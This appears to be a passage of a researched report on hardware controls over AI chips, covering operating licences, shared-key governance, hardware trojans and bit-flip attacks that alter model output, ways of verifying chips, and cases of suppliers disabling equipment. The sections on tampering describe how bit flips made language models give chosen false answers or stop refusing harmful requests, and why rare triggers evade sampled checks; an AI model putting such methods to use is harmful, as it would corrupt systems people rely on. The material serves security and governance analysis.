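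Short licences also make ordinary failures more serious. A three-day outage at the licensing office would stop 10% of chips with 30-day licences but under 2% of those with 180-day licences, unless their owners had renewed early.

### Region locks, connection limits and self-destruction

Region locking would require a chip to pass a location check to run. The chip would contact the landmark server and switch to a restricted mode if the reply came too slowly or not at all. This needs a live connection to measure network delay, whereas a licence can be delivered offline, for example on a disk sent by courier.

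Petrie and colleagues point out that whoever runs the landmarks could shut down a particular chip by ignoring its messages. The chip could leave its identity out of the messages, but the operator could then ignore all anonymous messages. Letting chips use landmarks run by several rival states might protect owners better. Even if the operator answered anonymous messages honestly, anonymity would only keep individual owners from being singled out. Someone who switched off all the landmarks near Jakarta could still stop every region-locked chip in the city.

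Connection limits would let chips run but make it hard to combine them into a cluster large enough for advanced training. In RAND's "fixed set" proposal, a chip could exchange data at high speed only with a group of chips approved in advance. Aarne, Fist and Withers discuss a limit of 1 gigabyte (GB) per second for connections outside the group, whereas the links between H100s in one server carry up to 900 GB per second.

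That limit may be too loose. A model with 10 billion parameters takes up 20 GB at two bytes each, so a group of chips could send a copy through a 1 GB/s connection in 20 seconds. According to Ansari, start-ups have trained models of this size across continents, and the chips training one of these models, INTELLECT-1, exchanged updates only once every 38 minutes. A model with a trillion parameters would take about 33 minutes to send, which is still less than the time between those exchanges. Ansari also cites doubts about whether training with so few exchanges can produce models as good as the best.

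Scher and Thiergart suggest a much tighter limit, with perhaps 128 chips in a group and only enough outside bandwidth for text. A group serving 10,000 users at 50 tokens a second each, with four bytes per token, would need to send about 2 megabytes per second. At that speed, the trillion-parameter model would take more than 11 days to send. Scher and Thiergart think data centers could apply such a limit with minor changes to existing technology if inspectors had physical access.

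A connection limit fixed at the factory never needs renewing, so it gives nobody a way to stop the chip later. That is a big advantage for Diffused AI, but owners who could only run models would depend on whoever had the unrestricted chips needed to train new ones.

The third option is permanent disablement. Petrie and colleagues would seal the chip in an enclosure that detects attempts to open it. The enclosure would then erase the chip's secrets, including the key that proves its identity, and could also blow many microscopic fuses so that the chip never worked again. They keep this system separate from everything that communicates with the outside world, so that nobody, including a distant government, could trigger it remotely. A false alarm, however, could destroy a chip worth tens of thousands of dollars.

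In *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang propose firmware that combines several of these features. The chips would report their location, need regular signatures to keep operating, and lock if someone tampered with them. They don't expect perfect security and want only to reduce the number of smuggled chips that work.

### Foster's planned bill

Congressman Bill Foster has returned to the idea of stopping chips from starting without a proper licence, which Reuters reported in May 2025 and the Chip Security Act never required. *Rep. Foster Says Nvidia Privately Told Him It Could Implement Chip Tracking* (2026), Bot Mutiny's account of an interview with MIT Technology Review, reports that he intends to introduce stricter legislation in 2027 that would require licences to operate advanced GPUs. A chip would need a valid licence before it could connect.

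Foster hasn't published a text, and the reports don't say how long the licences would last, who would issue them, or whether chips inside the United States would need them. "Connect" is also ambiguous. If it means connecting to a network, an owner might be able to run an unlicensed chip offline. If it means joining other chips, the law could stop large clusters without stopping single machines. Either version would be less strict than Foster's 2025 plan, which was to prevent chips from starting at all.

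### Flexible hardware-enabled guarantees

A plain operating licence only controls whether a chip can do anything or almost nothing. Petrie, Aarne, Nora Ammann and David "davidad" Dalrymple want finer controls that several governments could trust. They call these controls flexible hardware-enabled guarantees, or flexHEGs.

Each AI chip would share a tamper-proof enclosure with a second, smaller chip, the guarantee processor. All data going in and out would pass through the guarantee processor, which could keep signed records of the AI chip's work. These records could show, for example, that a company had trained a model with less than a certain amount of computing power, without revealing the model. The hardware and software designs would be public so rival governments could inspect them.

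The basic version would only verify claims. Owners could refuse to provide a proof, and other governments would have to respond through ordinary means such as sanctions or leaving the agreement. An optional version would also enforce rules. The guarantee processor might block training above a certain size, or allow it only if the model passed regular safety tests. It might also require a licence for very large training runs and restrict nothing else.

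Rules need updates, and an owner might avoid a stricter rule by never installing it. Petrie and colleagues therefore propose that each version of the firmware expire, perhaps after three months. Every rule-enforcing flexHEG would then in effect need a renewable licence, because whoever can withhold the next update could stop the chip once its current version expires.

To limit this power, the designers suggest a baseline set of rules that would apply after an update or licence expired. They compare it to a bill of rights. Small clusters could still run anything, and larger ones could run models that the authorities had once approved as safe. Most chips that serve users might never need a licence. But nobody could reliably fix a mistake in these rules later, because owners could stay on the old version. Aarne and Petrie expect the baseline to be too hard to build into early flexHEGs.

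No complete flexHEG exists. Scher and Thiergart thought in 2024 that one version could be designed and tested in under two years and then added to existing chips. Ansari notes that sending all data through a second processor may slow the chip, and that nobody has published an estimate of the slowdown. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025) argues that controls on the AI chip itself are particularly hard to secure, because improving them can delay or change the whole chip, and its maker has little commercial reason to accept that. It suggests using separate verification hardware instead. FlexHEGs also can't detect what someone will do with a result. A search for flaws in a bank's software looks the same whether the chip's owner wants to repair them or exploit them.

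### Three signatures out of five

Several governments could share control of the licences, so that no single one would have to hold the off-switch. If five states each held a key and a chip needed three signatures to renew its licence, any three states could stop the chips by refusing to sign, because only two possible signatures would be left. If the chips instead ran by default and three states had to sign an order to disable them, any three could block the order by refusing.

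When decisions need three of five states, it takes three states to stop the chips in both systems, whether by refusing to renew the licence or by ordering the chips disabled. If a war or a computer failure prevents three of them from acting, the chips stop under the licence system but keep running under the disablement system. The disablement system would be hard to enforce, though, because an owner could block the order.

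More generally, if $k$ of $n$ states must sign a renewal, it takes $n-k+1$ refusals to stop the chips. (Aarne and Petrie give $n-k$, which is one too few.) For five states:

| Signatures needed to renew | Refusals needed to stop the chips | Keys needed to forge a renewal |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5 | 1 |
| 2 | 4 | 2 |
| 3 | 3 | 3 |
| 4 | 2 | 4 |
| 5 | 1 | 5 |

The option in the top row, which Petrie and colleagues mention, gives owners the most protection from a shutdown, because any one friendly government could keep their chips running. For the same reason, the licences would be useless against a smuggler or a dangerous project that had one government's support. Under the option in the bottom row, every state would have a veto over the world's AI.

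In Aarne and Petrie's basic design for flexHEGs, all the major states must sign each firmware update, and updates expire. They describe how a state seeking to dominate the others could abuse this veto. If it had secretly found a way around the controls on its own chips, it could refuse to sign, and everyone else's chips would lock. Their main remedy is to let a smaller number of states extend the old version. But then a state could agree in public to stricter rules and quietly extend the old ones for its own data centers. If there are only three signatories, two of them could also use a majority rule to force concessions from the third.

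Dividing the keys helps only if the holders are really independent. Suppose a plotter has a 10% chance of gaining control of any one key. With a single authority, the chance of gaining control of the off-switch is 10%. With three keys needed out of five, it is

$$10(0.1)^3(0.9)^2 + 5(0.1)^4(0.9) + (0.1)^5 \approx 0.9\%$$

If three of the five states were close allies that usually followed Washington, the true figure would be much nearer to 10%.

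The maker's firmware key must also be divided. In Petrie's 2024 design, the authorities a chip trusts are listed in firmware that only its maker can sign. Even if five governments shared the licence key, Nvidia could still release firmware that accepted licences from a sixth or ignored licences altogether. FlexHEGs avoid this by requiring the states to sign the firmware too. Ansari rates shared control of training runs as speculative because nobody has built a prototype or settled what should happen when a signatory doesn't respond.

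### Stolen and destroyed keys

Someone who stole the licence key could sign unlimited licences for any chip. The thief couldn't use the key to stop chips, but could sell licences to smugglers or keep a banned project going. If someone destroyed every copy of the key, nobody could renew a licence and all the chips would eventually stop for good. Keeping more backups protects against this but makes the key easier to steal.

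Petrie recommends storing the keys in specialised security hardware, requiring several parties to sign, and using different keys for different batches of chips. The last measure would limit the damage from one theft. But the 2025 design puts the authority's public key permanently into the silicon. This stops an attacker from replacing it, and also stops the chips' owners from switching to a new key after a theft. A key in firmware is easier to replace, but anyone with the maker's signing key could do so.

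Even without a key, an intruder in the licensing office's network could delete requests, mark honest owners as smugglers or shut the service down. If licences lasted a few days, the office would have very little time to notice and repair this. Petrie suggests delivering licences in an emergency by satellite or on physically transported storage devices, which would help if the signing equipment still worked.

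### The argument over who should hold the off-switch

Ansari thinks the main objection to remote disablement is political. The power to disable chips would give whoever held it leverage over every country that imports them, and many of those countries would refuse to accept it. The International Atomic Energy Agency inspects reactors with the consent of their governments, but it can't shut them down remotely. Ansari also warns that established AI companies might influence a licensing system to keep out competitors, and that authoritarian governments might use one against their opponents.

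Diffused AI considers a single licensing office close to the worst case, because adding more chip owners doesn't reduce the chance that a would-be ruler takes over the office. Engineers couldn't fix this danger, because the system is designed to stop everyone's chips.

One reply is that a training limit applied to all chips can't easily single out one newspaper or opposition party, whereas an office that decides each licence separately can. Uniform rules help, but Aarne and Petrie admit that a majority of states could write one that slows a type of chip or model used mainly by one state. Uniform rules also offer little protection from someone who has secretly escaped them.

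The baseline rules are a better answer, if someone can make them work. Owners who could always run their existing models would keep much of their ability to detect and resist a plot. This protection would be strongest in the first months, because their models would gradually fall behind those of anyone still allowed to train new ones.

Aarne and Petrie also argue that governments would adopt anything this strong only if they thought AI was as dangerous as nuclear technology, and that they would then impose some kind of oversight anyway. In their view, FlexHEGs could at least make that oversight more private and give several states a say in it. That may be true of a worldwide treaty, but a government could introduce operating licences simply to curb smuggling. Foster's plan grew out of that concern, and the reports of it don't mention sharing the keys with other countries.

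A treaty may not need a way to disable chips. Aarne and Petrie think an agreement based only on verification would probably be more stable than one enforced through the chips, because a state that caught another cheating could immediately drop its own restrictions. Under an enforced agreement, it would first have to find a way to unlock its own chips while the cheater pulled ahead. Verification alone wouldn't stop a smuggler or a reckless company within days, but it would avoid giving governments a new way to turn off other people's AI.

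## Experiments in which altered hardware changes a model's output

The issuer of an operating licence can stop a chip, but someone who altered the chip itself might make the AI running on it work for them while it seemed to serve its owner. Researchers have done this with small image-recognition models. They have also made language models give false answers to a couple of chosen questions, but they needed full copies of the models and used errors in ordinary computer memory rather than an altered AI chip. Ruining a model's output is much easier. There seems to be no documented case of a maker of commercial AI accelerators doing either to a customer.

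### A hidden circuit that misreads stop signs

In *Evil from Within* (2023), Warnecke, Speith and colleagues hid a small extra circuit, called a hardware trojan, in a Xilinx AI accelerator. The accelerator ran on an FPGA, a chip whose circuits users can reconfigure after manufacture, so academics could alter it without having a new chip manufactured. As the weights of a model that recognised German traffic signs streamed into the accelerator, the trojan replaced 30 of them. The model then read a stop sign as a right-of-way sign if the picture contained a certain pattern.

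The pattern covered 6.25% of the picture and worked 78% of the time, with no change to the model file. On ordinary pictures, the model's accuracy stayed at about 94%, the same as without the trojan. The extra circuitry made the accelerator 0.24% larger and no slower. The paper gives the 30 weights as 0.069% of the model's parameters, but this implies a total of only about 43,500, roughly the size of the final layer alone, and the whole network has millions, so the true share is far smaller.

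Chip designers usually don't know which models their customers will run, so the attack has two stages. Someone builds an empty trojan into the chip, and later someone obtains a copy of the model, works out which weights to replace and loads the new values into the trojan. Warnecke and colleagues loaded the values by reconfiguring the FPGA. A GPU's circuits are fixed, so its trojan would need a built-in way to receive data after the sale, perhaps through a firmware update. The researchers argue that governments and multinational companies could carry out such an attack, and that the method would also work on chips like Google's TPU, though they didn't test it on one.

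Later work has made trojans simpler but has not moved to much larger models. In *HAMLOCK*, Amgain, Lobo and colleagues (2025) split the trojan between the model and the chip. They adjusted up to three of the model's artificial neurons to react strongly to a trigger, and added a tiny circuit that detected the reaction and changed the final answer. The attack worked almost every time on standard image tests, and the circuit added as little as 0.01% to the chip's area and power use. They designed it for specialised chips in small devices and did not consider commercial GPUs. *FINN-Tro* (2026) describes trojans that need no trigger in the picture, because they swap the scores of two possible answers each time a set number of calculations has passed. Its test models only recognised handwritten digits and small photographs.

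### One wrong bit in an Nvidia GPU

In *GPUHammer*, Lin, Qu and Saileshwar (2025) of the University of Toronto ruined models on an ordinary Nvidia GPU without altering its circuits. They used Rowhammer, a known weakness of computer memory in which very rapid access to some memory cells can flip bits stored in their neighbours. They produced eight flips on an RTX A6000, a workstation card, and a single flip was enough to ruin any of five image models. The best of the five fell from 80% accuracy to 0.02%, below the 0.1% expected from random guessing among the test's 1,000 categories.

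The damage depended on which bit flipped. The models stored each weight as a 16-bit number, with one bit for the sign, five for the exponent, which sets the scale, and ten for the digits. Flipping the highest exponent bit from 0 to 1 multiplies a weight by

$$2^{16} = 65{,}536$$

so a weight of 0.01 becomes about 655 and swamps everything around it. The two flips that landed among the digit bits changed a weight by about 6% at most, and accuracy by less than 0.1 percentage points.

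The attacker in this experiment was another customer sharing the GPU, and the card's error correction was off. Lin and colleagues found no flips on an A100, which uses the same general type of stacked memory as the leading AI chips. They recommended turning on error correction, which slowed AI programs by 3–10%, but error correction is no longer a reliable defence on workstation cards. In *GPUThor*, Lin, Qu and colleagues (2026) got up to 23,500 times as many flips on four Nvidia models. With error correction on, they still crashed an A6000 about once an hour and showed that an ordinary user could gain administrator rights.

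Nvidia writes the firmware and drivers that manage its chips' memory, so it would not need Rowhammer to damage a model running on them. The experiment is relevant to what a chipmaker could do mainly because it shows how fragile a model is.

### Why sabotage is easier than steering

The Toronto researchers didn't need to know which weight they were changing. They moved the model to a random new position in memory before each attempt, and after eight attempts they had almost always destroyed its accuracy. One huge error spreads through every later calculation, so a saboteur has very many possible targets. But someone who wants to steer the model has to find the few changes that produce one particular wrong answer and leave the rest of its behaviour intact.

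Guo, Chakrabarti and Fan (2026), in *TFL*, tested bit-flip attacks on language models with 8 to 14 billion weights. An earlier method destroyed these models with one or two flipped bits. Guo and colleagues needed between 3 and 14 carefully chosen flips to make them give false answers to two questions, about the first US president and the world's highest mountain. After four flips, one model gave the plausible wrong answers William Henry Harrison and Mount Chimborazo but still solved 81% of a set of maths problems. Making it give names with no connection to the questions took 32 flips and lowered its maths score to 60%.

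They had full access to the weights and flipped bits in a desktop computer's memory, not on a GPU. *Targeted Bit-Flip Attacks on LLM-Based Agents* (2026) has since extended the approach to AI agents, which carry out tasks in several steps. These attacks still fall far short of creating a secret loyalty, which would have to work in situations the attacker hadn't foreseen. But some broad changes may be easy. Guo and colleagues cite an attack that used fewer than 25 bit flips to make language models stop refusing harmful requests. An attacker might therefore find it easier to make someone else's AI reckless than to make it secretly loyal.

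### What changes with a large language model

The traffic-sign model was an easy target because it was one fixed file on one chip and could give only a few dozen answers. Companies that run large language models change them often. Warnecke and colleagues found that their replacement weights mostly still worked after a little more training of the model, but the trojan as they built it would activate only for the original version. A completely new model would need a new set of replacements.

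A large model is also spread over many chips. Storing a trillion weights at one byte each takes at least 13 H100s, and each chip handles only part of the work for many users at once. Altering the final layer was enough in Guo and colleagues' experiment, so the attacker might need to alter only the chips that hold that layer, but would have to know which ones they were.

Storage formats also complicate these attacks, because the same weight has different bits in 16-bit, 8-bit and 4-bit versions of a model. When Warnecke and colleagues limited their backdoor to two or three very large changes, converting the model to 8 bits altered 43,739 values. That was nearly the whole final layer and far too many for a trojan to store, so they had to make smaller changes to more weights. Whole-number formats also limit sabotage, because no single bit flip can make a weight 65,536 times larger.

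To steer a particular language model reliably, someone working through the chip would probably need to know:

- the model's weights, or those of a closely related version;
- the number format, and the order in which the software stores the weights;
- which chips handle which parts of the model;
- what the chosen situation looks like in the numbers passing through the chip;
- when the owner changes any of these.

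A chip's maker can find this out more easily than most attackers. Many models have public weights, and Nvidia writes much of the software that arranges a model on its chips. Keeping the weights private makes a model harder to attack but perhaps not safe, since *Invisible Hands* (2025) presents a method for steering language models without knowing their weights. A maker that wanted to interfere would probably find it easier to change the software libraries than to hide circuits in the silicon, but owners could compare results from the new and old versions of the libraries.

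### Comparing chips from different makers

Warnecke and colleagues suggest running many inputs through both the accelerator and ordinary software and comparing the outputs. An owner could also compare Nvidia's chips with AMD's or Google's, since rival makers are unlikely to have planted the same trojan. A second Nvidia chip is a poorer check because it might contain the same one.

The difficulty is that unaltered chips also give different results, because they round after each addition and different chips add numbers in different orders. In *Hardware-Triggered Backdoors*, Möller, Imgrund and colleagues (2026) gave two Nvidia chips a calculation whose exact answer is 1. The A100 returned 0.99999994 and the H100 0.99999905. Such differences matter when a language model has two almost equally likely options for the next word, because one different word can change everything that follows. *Accelerating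 the Mitigation of LLM Inference Nondeterminism Across GPU Architectures* (Cooper, Jeong and colleagues, 2026) cites tests in which reasoning models' answers to nearly every problem diverged within about 100 tokens when the hardware or settings changed. Chips from different makers also run different software, which adds to the discrepancies.

Checkers can avoid the snowballing by giving the reference machine the text that the suspect chip has already produced and having it compute only the next token. Karvonen, Reuter and colleagues (2025) found in *DiFR* that more than 98% of tokens matched when they used this method with the same random choices on both sides. Where the tokens differed, they also measured how much more likely the reference machine rated its own choice. This should help a lot against steering, because rounding changes only near-ties. In one of the models that Guo and colleagues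 attacked, the correct "George" was originally about 8,000 times as likely as "John", so rounding error would not explain a switch to John Adams. A changed verdict on a borderline loan application would be much harder to distinguish from noise. Mixing types of GPU also increases the normal noise, and the method requires trustworthy reference hardware.

More careful control of the arithmetic can remove much of the noise. Cooper and colleagues wrote code that fixes the order of additions and gives identical results on three generations of Nvidia chips, though only for the model's main layers. *Hawkeye* (2026) reproduces Nvidia's matrix multiplication exactly on ordinary processors. Cankaya (2026), in *Bit-Exact AI Inference Verification Without Performance Tradeoffs*, imitated a complete small language model. In one 4,000-token test, none of 71 million intermediate values differed from the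 GPU's.

An owner could therefore check an Nvidia chip on an Intel or AMD processor and treat any difference as a real discrepancy. To do so, the owner must know the type of GPU, the exact weights, the software versions, how the model was divided among chips, and how many requests the GPU was processing at once. Cankaya tested the full imitation only on Nvidia chips and on a model much simpler than today's best, so it isn't yet a test any data center could adopt.

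### Rare triggers and innocent errors

Even an exact comparison can miss tampering that seldom happens. If a chip alters a share $p$ of its answers and the owner checks $k$ of them at random, the chance of catching at least one is

$$1-(1-p)^k$$

With 3,200 checks, an owner has a 96% chance of catching a chip that alters one answer in a thousand, but only a 0.3% chance if it alters one in a million. Reaching 95% in the second case would take about three million checks. Owners can improve their odds by keeping records and recomputing the answers that led to important decisions, since an attacker would most want to change those.

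Only someone who has the weights can repeat the calculation, and *FlashProve-Next* (2026) notes that customers of closed models don't have them. Attestation doesn't help either if they suspect the chip's maker, because it relies on the maker's keys and firmware. Cryptographers can prove that a calculation was correct without revealing the model, but according to *FlashProve-Next*, the most efficient full system takes 71 to 93 times as long as the model needs to process a prompt. It also proves the result for a simplified version of the model, not the one that runs.

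A discrepancy may come from a random defect rather than a trojan in the chip's design. *Self-Verifying Measurement Records* (Alpay and Başaran, 2026) cites studies of large data centers in which roughly one processor core in a thousand gave wrong arithmetic results without reporting an error. Repeating the calculation on another chip of the same type helps identify the cause, because an error from a random defect should disappear, while one from a trojan in the design should remain. The discrepancy could also come from the model. Möller and colleagues altered image models so that they misread a chosen picture on one type of Nvidia GPU but not on another, without any tampering with the chips. A single step of further training removed at least 94% of these backdoors.

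### No documented case by an AI chip maker

Researchers carried out all the tampering described here. Amgain and colleagues, who argue that the threat deserves urgent attention, acknowledge a "lack of widespread observation of incidents" involving AI accelerators. They cite reported backdoors in military FPGAs and in components that control how devices start up, but these are not AI accelerators. China also offered no evidence of altered output when it made its accusation against the H20.

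Tampering could also go unnoticed for a long time. Karvonen and colleagues describe a bug in Anthropic's service that made its models worse for weeks before anyone identified it, even though some users who wrote in English got Thai or Chinese characters in the replies.

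## Equipment disabled or degraded by its supplier in other industries

There seems to be no public case of a seller remotely disabling AI chips it had sold, so the best evidence about this power comes from other equipment. SpaceX has openly restricted what Ukraine's army could do with its satellite links. Researchers found hidden locks in Polish trains, though the manufacturer denies installing them. CrowdStrike, a security company, disabled millions of computers by mistake. In the other three cases, there is no evidence that anyone used the power, and people disagreed about whether it existed or how much it mattered.

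| Case | Who held the control | Did anyone use it? | Nearest equivalent for AI chips |
|---|---|---|---|
| Newag trains | The manufacturer, according to the researchers | Yes, but Newag denies it | A hidden lock in signed firmware |
| ASML machines in Taiwan | ASML, and reportedly its customer TSMC | No | A shutdown command that the owner accepts |
| Starlink and Starshield | SpaceX, and reportedly the White House | Yes in 2022–23; disputed in 2026 | Renting chips from a cloud company |
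| F-35 fighters | The US government and Lockheed Martin | Not against delivered jets | Withholding drivers and firmware |
| CrowdStrike | CrowdStrike | Only by accident | A faulty driver that everyone installs at once |
| Claude at the Pentagon | Anthropic, over future versions | No evidence of it | A restriction in the next firmware version |

### Trains that locked up in other companies' workshops

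In 2022 SPS, an independent Polish workshop, serviced Impuls trains that Newag had built for the Lower Silesian Railway. The trains wouldn't start afterward, and the mechanics could find nothing wrong with them. BadCyber's *Dieselgate, but for trains* reports that the railway lost the use of its six longest trains and had to cut its timetable, and that each day a train stood in the workshop cost over $1,000 in penalties. Newag said a "safety system" had blocked the trains, but its 20,000 pages of instructions didn't mention one. Somebody at SPS searched Google for "Polish hackers" and found Dragon Sector, a team that had done well in hacking competitions.

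Dragon Sector copied the software from the trains' onboard computers and found code that immobilised a train under certain conditions, some of which used GPS. If the train stood still for long enough within the coordinates of a competitor's workshop, it would not start again. *Locks in Newag trains* (Michał Kowalczyk, 2025), a talk by one of the researchers, describes a secret combination of buttons that released the lock.

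The researchers reported their findings to the Polish authorities in 2022, according to Gizmodo's *How a group of train hackers exposed a right to repair*, and the findings appeared in the press in December 2023. Newag denied disabling the trains. 404 Media's *Polish hackers repaired trains the manufacturer artificially bricked* reported that Newag also threatened to sue and demanded that the railway take the repaired trains out of service because hacking might have made them unsafe.

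Newag sued SPS and the researchers for copyright infringement in August 2024, seeking almost 6 million złoty (about €1.4 million). But Newag undermined its own safety complaint by stating in its court filing that the researchers had not installed any modified software, as a repost on mjd.id.au (2024) pointed out. The copyright claim may also have problems, because the European Union's highest court ruled in 2021 that a lawful user may decompile a program to correct errors in it.

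Dragon Sector wasn't a neutral investigator, because it was working for SPS, which was competing with Newag for maintenance work. Still, it is hard to think of an innocent reason for a train's software to contain the coordinates of rival workshops. Poland's competition office opened an investigation into Newag over the affair, and the company got a lot of bad publicity, but it has kept winning orders.

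Of the six cases, this one most resembles what China's regulator suspected in the H20. The locks needed no signal from Newag, so disconnecting the trains from every network wouldn't have stopped them. No one noticed the locks until they caused trouble, and then it took specialists to find them.

The owner of an Nvidia chip would be worse off than SPS in one way, because most of the firmware is closed and the chip rejects unsigned replacements. But Newag benefited from its locks because trains have to visit a workshop, and the locks stopped trains a few at a time. Someone who wanted to neutralise rival AI owners would have to stop thousands of chips at once, which would be much harder to pass off as a string of faults.

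### ASML's reported off-switch in Taiwan

ASML, the only maker of the most advanced lithography machines, can reportedly shut down the ones it has sold to TSMC in Taiwan. Bloomberg Law's *ASML, TSMC Can Disable Chip Machines If China Invades Taiwan* (2024) attributes this to anonymous sources. US officials had privately asked the Dutch and Taiwanese governments what would happen to the machines in a war. When the Dutch government asked ASML, the company assured it that the machines could be disabled remotely. The Netherlands has also run simulations of an invasion, according to the Bangkok Post's *Taiwanese chip giant has invasion defence ready*.

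Nobody has published a technical description of the feature, and Bloomberg got no comment from ASML or TSMC, as Wccftech's *U.S. Assured Of Remote Kill Switch For Advanced Chip Making Machines* (2024) noted. It therefore isn't clear whether ASML can send a command that stops a machine at once, or whether TSMC could block it. An invader who captured a factory intact could try cutting its network connection before such a command arrived.

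That might not keep the factory going for long. In 2022 Mark Liu, then TSMC's chairman, told CNN that an invasion would make the company's factories inoperable because they depend on constant contact with suppliers abroad for materials, spare parts and diagnosis. The remote shut-off would mainly make the factories stop sooner.

ASML doesn't seem to have lost any customers because of the report. A chipmaker that dislikes an off-switch has no other company to buy these machines from. TSMC may also welcome the switch, since its stated purpose is to keep an invader from using TSMC's factories.

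ASML's ability to shut down its machines differs from a kill switch that a foreign AI owner would fear mainly because TSMC appears to accept it. ASML has also sold only a few hundred of these machines, each about the size of a bus, to a handful of companies, and its own engineers help maintain them. Nvidia has sold millions of chips, many to customers it has no regular contact with. A shutdown command would be far harder to deliver to all those chips, and many more people would have a reason to block it.

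### Starlink's limits and the Starshield dispute

Ukraine's army has relied on Starlink, SpaceX's satellite internet service, since the first weeks of the Russian invasion in 2022. That September Elon Musk, who runs SpaceX, refused to turn on coverage near Crimea for a Ukrainian drone-boat attack on the Russian fleet. Reuters reported in 2025 that Musk had also ordered engineers to cut coverage in parts of southern Ukraine during a Ukrainian offensive in autumn 2022. SpaceX called the report inaccurate. In February 2023 SpaceX's president, Gwynne Shotwell, publicly acknowledged that the company had taken steps to stop Ukraine from controlling drones through Starlink.

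SpaceX has also used this power to help Ukraine. In February 2026 the company and the Ukrainian government introduced a list of approved terminals. Terminals not on the list stopped working, including many that Russian troops had been using. This is close to an operating licence granted by the Ukrainian government.

The 2026 dispute concerns Starshield, the version of the service for governments and armed forces. In October Ukrainian officials complained that weapons guided through Starshield were losing their connection above a certain speed. Reuters reported, citing unnamed sources, that the order to limit Starshield had come from inside the White House (Banco and Slattery, 2026, *Order to limit Starshield for Ukraine came from inside White House*). SpaceX later restored the service.

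In November President Zelensky said the Musk-owned satellite system had been throttled again. *Zelensky says Musk-owned satellite system throttled again* (Ravid, 2026) reported that the slowdown came while two American negotiators, Steve Witkoff and Jared Kushner, were meeting Vladimir Putin. Some Ukrainian officials thought the US government was pressuring them to give up territory. *100% of Starshield missions were failing by day three* (Katola, 2026) reported that links dropped above 161 km/h, whereas Russia's Geran-5 jet drones can fly at up to 600 km/h. A Ukrainian official said every mission was failing by the third day.

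A SpaceX official told Howard Altman (2026), in *Ukraine Says Starshield Disruptions Are Back As U.S. Negotiators Meet With Putin*: "This is false. There has been no change." A few days later, the company attributed the slowdown to technical problems in October and November, according to *SpaceX объяснила замедление Starshield техническими проблемами* (2026) in the Russian newspaper Kommersant. Both statements can be true if the first meant only that SpaceX hadn't changed its policy.

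A deliberate limit in October seems fairly likely, because Reuters' sources were specific about where the order came from. The November case is harder to judge. The reported threshold of exactly 100 miles per hour looks more like a setting than a fault. But the figure comes from the Ukrainian side, which may have rounded it, and a technical problem could also affect fast-moving terminals first. Altman couldn't verify the claims independently.

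Ukraine could do little about it. The country is building its own satellite network, but its officials admit that this won't come close to replacing SpaceX's. SpaceX may eventually lose some business over the affair, since at least one major Ukrainian arms maker is reconsidering its dependence on Starlink.

The dispute shows that users can notice at once that equipment has slowed down but be unable to prove why. A cloud company could create the same uncertainty for people who rent its chips. For example, it could slow the connections between machines, which would spoil large training runs without affecting small jobs, and then blame a fault. Someone who owns the chips is much better protected, because a GPU with a working driver can run offline, whereas a satellite terminal is useless without the supplier's satellites.

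### Fighter jets without a kill switch

In March 2025, after President Trump paused military aid to Ukraine, European newspapers began asking whether the United States could switch off the F-35 fighters it had sold to its allies. The governments and companies involved all denied that it could. TWZ's *You Don’t Need A Kill Switch To Hobble Exported F-35s* quotes the head of Belgium's armed forces, General Frederik Vansina, who said the F-35 was "not a remote-controlled aircraft". The Swiss defence ministry said outsiders could not block its jets by interfering with their electronics. On 18 March the Pentagon office that runs the programme said "there is no kill switch", according to Lockheed Martin's *There Is No Kill Switch*.

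Like Nvidia's, these denials are hard to verify, and they come from the sellers and from buyers who had already committed billions. But there is no evidence of a switch, and the rumour appears to have started on social media.

Stacie Pettyjohn of the Center for a New American Security told Breaking Defense (2025) that the F-35 has no kill switch, but that the United States could hobble the jets by cutting off maintenance, spare parts and access to its computer networks. The F-35 depends on American software updates and on regularly revised files that help it recognise enemy radars. Without new files it would still fly, but its pilots would gradually become less able to identify threats.

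If the United States withdrew support for the F-35, allies could still draw on maintenance centres in Norway and Italy and on stocks of spare parts in Europe, according to National Security Journal.

Cutting off the supply of parts can take a long time to disable equipment. The United States delivered 79 F-14 fighters to Iran before the revolution of 1979 and then stopped supplying parts. Iran kept some of them flying for more than 40 years by taking parts from others, making parts itself and smuggling in the rest. The F-35 would probably decline faster because it relies much more on software. The strongest known use of American control over the F-35 so far has been refusing to deliver jets. In 2019 the United States expelled Turkey from the programme for buying a Russian air-defence system, and kept the jets that Turkey had ordered.

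The doubts still put sales at risk. Canada had planned to buy 88 F-35s but is contractually committed to only 16, and Sweden's Saab is offering its Gripen fighter in place of the other 72, according to National Security Journal. Unlike ASML's customers, air forces have alternatives, even if less capable ones.

The equivalent for AI chips would be Nvidia no longer providing drivers and firmware. A GPU should be less affected than a jet, since it has no engine to overhaul and the rest of the data center keeps running if one unit fails. But fighters stay in service for decades, so a ten-year-old jet may still be a match for most opponents, whereas nobody would expect a GPU of that age to compete with newer ones.

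### Seventy-eight minutes of a bad update

CrowdStrike sells a security program called Falcon, which runs deep inside Windows to spot attackers. At 04:09 UTC on 19 July 2024, the company sent out a small configuration file meant to help detect a new kind of attack. It withdrew the file at 05:27, as Computer Weekly's *CrowdStrike blames outage on content configuration update* reported. Microsoft estimated that about 8.5 million Windows computers had crashed by then. They were under 1% of all Windows machines, but they belonged to airlines, hospitals and other large organisations, according to TechTarget's *CrowdStrike*.

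The cause was a small mismatch. The new file told Falcon to compare 21 pieces of information, but the program supplied only 20. When Falcon tried to read the last one, it read memory it shouldn't have, and because Falcon runs deep in the system, Windows crashed too. CrowdStrike had relied partly on tests from March, which had not exposed the mismatch.

Customers could delay new versions of the program, and many careful ones did, but at the time they could not delay configuration files. Computers that were switched off during those 78 minutes were unaffected, as were those running Linux or macOS, which did not use the file, according to CrowdStrike's *Technical Details*. For the rest, a technician often had to go to each computer, start it in recovery mode and delete the file. CrowdStrike's *External Technical Root Cause Analysis* (2024) reports that about 99% of the company's Windows installations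 were back online by 29 July, ten days later.

Delta Air Lines estimated its losses at $500 million and sued CrowdStrike. CrowdStrike's share price fell by about a third in two weeks but recovered within a year, and nearly all its customers stayed.

This is the clearest demonstration that one supplier can disable millions of machines through an ordinary, genuinely signed update, without a backdoor. The number of computers that crashed was not far below the roughly 10 million AI chips Nvidia had shipped by the end of 2025. Someone causing such a failure deliberately could have made the damage much harder to repair.

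By contrast, operators decide when to install Nvidia's updates, so they can try them on a few machines first. Doing so would have caught CrowdStrike's mistake within minutes. But a large cloud company chooses the drivers for its whole fleet, so a careless rollout there could take down many customers' AI at once. Recovery might be quicker than in 2024, because administrators can usually reach a server's management computer remotely. The exception would be an update that damaged the firmware itself, since only Nvidia can sign a replacement.

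### The Pentagon's fear of its AI supplier

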